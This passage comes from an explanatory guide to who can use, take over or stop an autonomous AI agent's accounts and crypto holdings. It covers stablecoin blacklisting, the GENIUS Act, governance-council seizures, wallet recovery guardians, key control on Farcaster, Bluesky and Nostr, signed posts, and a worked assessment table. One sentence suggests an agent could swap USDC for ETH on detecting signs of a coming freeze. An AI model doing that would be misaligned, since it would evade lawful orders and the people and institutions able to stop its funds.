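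Freezes also happen in quieter periods. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026) reports that in twelve months Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding over $2.24 billion. That averages about $460,000 per address, though a few very large balances probably make up much of the total. Tether has removed only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blacklisted. That rate doesn't measure an honest holder's chances of a successful objection, since most thieves presumably don't contest a freeze.

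### Who can get an address blocked

Under its access denial policy, Circle blocks an address only if USDC's own security is threatened, for example by the theft of a key that creates new tokens, or if a law or an order from a court or government authority with jurisdiction over the company requires it. The harbour master therefore can't have the agent's USDC blocked by writing to Circle about a wrong tide table. Circle can't block individual tokens, so a block covers all the USDC at the address. Circle may lift the block once the authority confirms that the order no longer applies.

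A freeze depends on somebody keeping a legal basis for it. After the 2023 theft from Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, Circle blocked three addresses under a US seizure warrant. The Justice Department later lifted the warrant because it couldn't identify the thieves. In October 2025 liquidators asked a New York bankruptcy court to intervene, and the judge ordered Circle to keep about $63 million frozen, according to Cryptonews' *Multichain Wins Ruling to Freeze $63M in Stolen USDC*. Because nobody had to know who held the keys, the case is a good model for a claim against an agent whose builders say it has no owner.

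After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi served its order on the wallets themselves. *Stablecoins* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that the order reached about 26,000 addresses through the blockchain and told the unknown thieves to disclose their assets under oath. A court could serve an agent's wallet in the same way, but a simple program, such as one that posts tide tables, wouldn't read or answer the order. The court also told 18 companies, including Circle, to keep their existing freezes in place, and that instruction would work against an agent. The court file also listed $1.42 billion in bitcoin, which has no issuer who could block it.

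An outsider can check whether an address is blocked. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Check if a USDC Address Is Blacklisted* (2026) recommends calling `isBlacklisted` on Circle's official contract for the relevant network. A result of `false` applies only at the time of the check, so followers should check again before they send money.

### What the GENIUS Act adds

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows American companies to issue payment stablecoins only if they have "the technological capability to comply, and will comply" with any lawful order to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of their tokens. The order must be a final one, issued under federal law by a court or an authorised federal agency. It must also identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also be able to block transactions that break federal or state law.

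The order is addressed to the issuer, so it does not matter that nobody can instruct the agent. The right to a review is less useful to an agent than to a person, because the Act counts only individuals and organisations as persons. Somebody such as Lena would probably have to claim the tokens.

The Act's exemption for wallets in which individuals keep their own tokens doesn't affect the duty to obey freezing orders. It exempts transactions through such wallets from the section on who may issue and sell stablecoins, and the freezing duty is in the next section. The exemption also refers to "an individual's own custody", which hardly describes an agent.

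Two Treasury agencies, FinCEN and OFAC, proposed rules for payment stablecoin issuers in April 2026. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, issuers would have to carry out lawful orders even on tokens held by people who never dealt with them. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that customer checks would apply only to an issuer's direct dealings. So an agent that receives USDC as donations would never have to identify itself to Circle, but Circle would have to be able to freeze its balance. Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June, and the rules would take effect twelve months after the final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

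An agent can't easily avoid a freeze by choosing a foreign stablecoin. The GENIUS Act bars American trading platforms from offering one unless its issuer can and will obey lawful orders. O'Donoghue's *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* reports that the Treasury is also considering whether platforms should check a token's contract for functions to seize, freeze and burn. A stablecoin without these functions might still exist, but the agent would struggle to find anyone in the United States to exchange it.

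An agent can hold ETH, which nobody can freeze on the main network, but the price swings are awkward for a program that pays its server rent in dollars. It could also keep USDC and swap it for ETH if it detects signs of a coming freeze before Circle acts.

### Other exceptions to sole key control

Many smaller tokens also have administrators. An agent that launches its own token, as those of Spore.fun do, may control the wallet that holds it while the deployer can still pause transfers or create new tokens. The deployer could then make the agent's holdings worthless by creating enough new tokens, without needing the wallet key. An assessor should look up which addresses have these powers and who holds their keys.

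The people who govern some networks can move an account's funds without its key. Arbitrum One is a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and any nine of the twelve members of its security council can change its core software. In April 2026 the council moved about 30,766 ETH away from the address of a thief who had robbed the project KelpDAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council, in a single step, replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could impersonate the sender of a transaction, sent the ETH to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it, and restored the old contract. Users who replied to the notice mostly approved, but several asked when the council may do this again, since it had published no criteria.

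Arbitrum's token holders can also decide who gets frozen assets. In December 2026 a vote on giving Binance 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, the network's token, reached quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Ethereum's main network has no such council. In 2016 most of its users adopted a software change that took back money stolen from The DAO, an investment fund, but they have not done this for later thefts. The same key controls the same address on Ethereum and Arbitrum One, so a claim that an agent "has 10 ETH" is incomplete unless the builders name the network.

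The wallet may also be a smart contract that holds the money and lists both a signing key and a group of recovery guardians, such as five people of whom any three can install a new key. The change often takes effect only after some days, during which the current key can cancel it. Guardians can restore access when a key is lost, but they can also take the wallet from an agent that still has its key. An assessor should treat them like any other group on the access map and check whether Lena alone holds enough guardian keys to install a new signing key.

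An outsider can tell the two kinds of wallet apart by looking up the address, because a plain key address has no code attached. Since 2025, however, the holder of a plain key can sign a transaction that delegates the address to a contract, which adds a reference to that contract at the address. The contract's rules may then let other people spend from the address. The original key still works, so the agent might be able to use the wallet without being the only one who can.

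### Social names that rest partly on keys

A few social networks have adopted the wallet's design, so builders have an alternative to X. None of the three below depends on a single company's password database, but they divide control over a name differently.

Farcaster registers numbered accounts in a smart contract on OP Mainnet, another network built on top of Ethereum. Each number belongs to an address, and whoever holds that address's key decides which apps may post. Each account also has a recovery address, whose holder can move the account to a new owner at any time without the current owner's signature. When a person signs up through an app, the recovery address usually belongs to the app's company. An enclave program that has the owner's key can replace the recovery address, and anyone can look up whether it has. Until it does, the company can take over the account.

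A Farcaster account's readable name is controlled separately from the account. The operator of the server that issues free names can reclaim them, for example from impersonators, while a name ending in .eth is recorded on Ethereum and lasts as long as somebody pays for it. Apps can only hide an account's posts. The account also has to rent storage, and the network may delete its old posts if the agent stops paying.

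Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, in which every account has a permanent identifier and a public directory records who controls it. Up to five ranked rotation keys can sign changes to that record. If a lower-ranked key signs a change, any higher-ranked key can overturn it within 72 hours, after which the change stands.

The ranking of the keys affects when a handover becomes final. Suppose Lena's key ranks first and the program's key second, and at noon on Monday the program signs a change that removes Lena's key. Lena can undo this until noon on Thursday, so an attestation made on Monday afternoon doesn't prove that the program has sole control. If Lena instead signs the change with her top key and leaves the program's key as the only one, the handover is final at once because no higher key exists to undo it.

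Bluesky's servers hold the rotation keys for most users, so an agent with an ordinary account and a secret password is no better off than on X. If the agent's program holds the top key, Bluesky can still hide the account in its app or stop hosting it, but the agent can move to another server and keep its identifier and followers, provided it has a copy of its posts. The directory's operator could refuse to record a change but can't sign one itself. The account's readable name is a domain name, so Bluesky can withdraw a name ending in bsky.social, and the registrar or holder of any other domain can point it elsewhere.

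Nostr has the simplest design. A key identifies each user and signs their posts, which servers called relays store and pass on. Nobody can take over the identity without copying the key, and nobody can recover it. If a thief copies the key, both the thief and the agent can post, and followers have no accepted way to tell their posts apart. A relay can refuse the agent's posts, which hides them from people who read only that relay. Some users link their key to a readable name on a website, and whoever runs the website can give that name to a different key.

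### Signing posts with the wallet key

Nous Research, one of TEE_HEE's makers, suggests that an agent could get some of the benefits of a key-controlled identity on X by signing each post with its private key. Followers would treat only signed posts as coming from the AI. Their software would compute the signer's address from the post and the signature, then check that it matches the address in the attestation.

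With this scheme, the deployer's access to the X password would matter less. When TEE_HEE's builders were due to get the password back after a week, they could have posted whatever they liked, but they couldn't have signed it. Nous Research describes this only in a parenthesis, and several details need care:

- An old signed post stays valid. Someone could repost last week's tide table from another account, so the signature should also cover the date, a serial number and the account's permanent number at X.
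- A signature can't show that a post is missing. Serial numbers would reveal a gap, though not whether X or somebody with the password deleted the post.
- An ordinary Ethereum signature takes 130 characters in the usual notation, almost half of the 280 that X allows in a free account's post. The agent could publish the signatures on a website instead.
- A signed message can sometimes move money. Circle's contract accepts signed permissions that a third party can submit, so a program that signs any text it receives might sign away its USDC. A separate key for posts avoids this, if the wallet key signs a single statement naming it.

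The signature also covers only who published the text, so TEE_HEE's program would have signed whatever the outside model service sent it.

Signed posts would be most useful after a ban. If X suspended the tide-table account, impostors could open replacements, but only the agent could produce the right signature. It could also announce where it had moved through its wallet, because an Ethereum transaction has a field for arbitrary data, and X couldn't delete the message. But sailors would need to know the wallet's address already and think to look there. The follower list, the recommendations and the habit of opening the app would all stay with X. The agent would therefore still have its identity but would have to rebuild most of its audience.

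### A complete assessment

Suppose the tide-table agent now has a mailbox at Tuta, the X account, 5 ETH at Kraken, 10 ETH and 10,000 USDC in its own wallet, and a free Farcaster name. Lena lives in the EEA, and the Kraken account is in her name. The program replaced every password and the mailbox's recovery phrase, and it generated the wallet key inside the enclave and kept no copy elsewhere. The wallet is a plain key address on Ethereum's main network. An assessor finds two unresolved issues. Lena's phone number was once on the X account, and the program never changed the Farcaster recovery address, which still belongs to the company whose app Lena used to sign up.

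| Holding | Who can use it | Who can take it over, and how | Who can stop it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The program; Tuta can copy new messages as they arrive | Anyone who obtains the new recovery phrase | Tuta, by closing it |
| X account | The program; X, by writing to its own database | Lena, if X's staff restore her old number and she resets the password by text; X's staff, with a support tool; Tuta, by copying a reset link | X, by a lock or a suspension |
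| 5 ETH at Kraken | The program, through the login or an API key | Lena, by proving her identity to Kraken; a creditor, through a court order to Kraken | Kraken, by refusing withdrawals or suspending the account; Lena, by closing it |
| 10 ETH in the wallet | The program | Nobody, short of an attack that extracts the key from the enclave | Nobody by decision; Lena, by switching off the machine for good |
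| 10,000 USDC in the wallet | The program, while the address is off Circle's blacklist | Nobody under the present contract, short of the same attack; Circle could change the contract | Circle, by blacklisting the address, normally on an official order |
| Farcaster name | The program and any app it has approved | The app's company, by moving the account through the recovery address; the operator of the name server, by reassigning the name | Apps, by hiding the posts |

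The program can close one of the remaining recovery routes itself by changing the Farcaster recovery address. It can't remove Lena's old number from X's records, so the claim that she has no way back into the X account stays false for as long as X keeps the number.

If the enclave machine broke down for good, Lena could recover the 5 ETH with her passport and perhaps the X account with her phone, and the app's company could recover the Farcaster account. Tuta could not restore the mailbox. The 10 ETH and the 10,000 USDC would stay at their address, and a sailor who had won damages against the agent could see the balance but not collect any of it.
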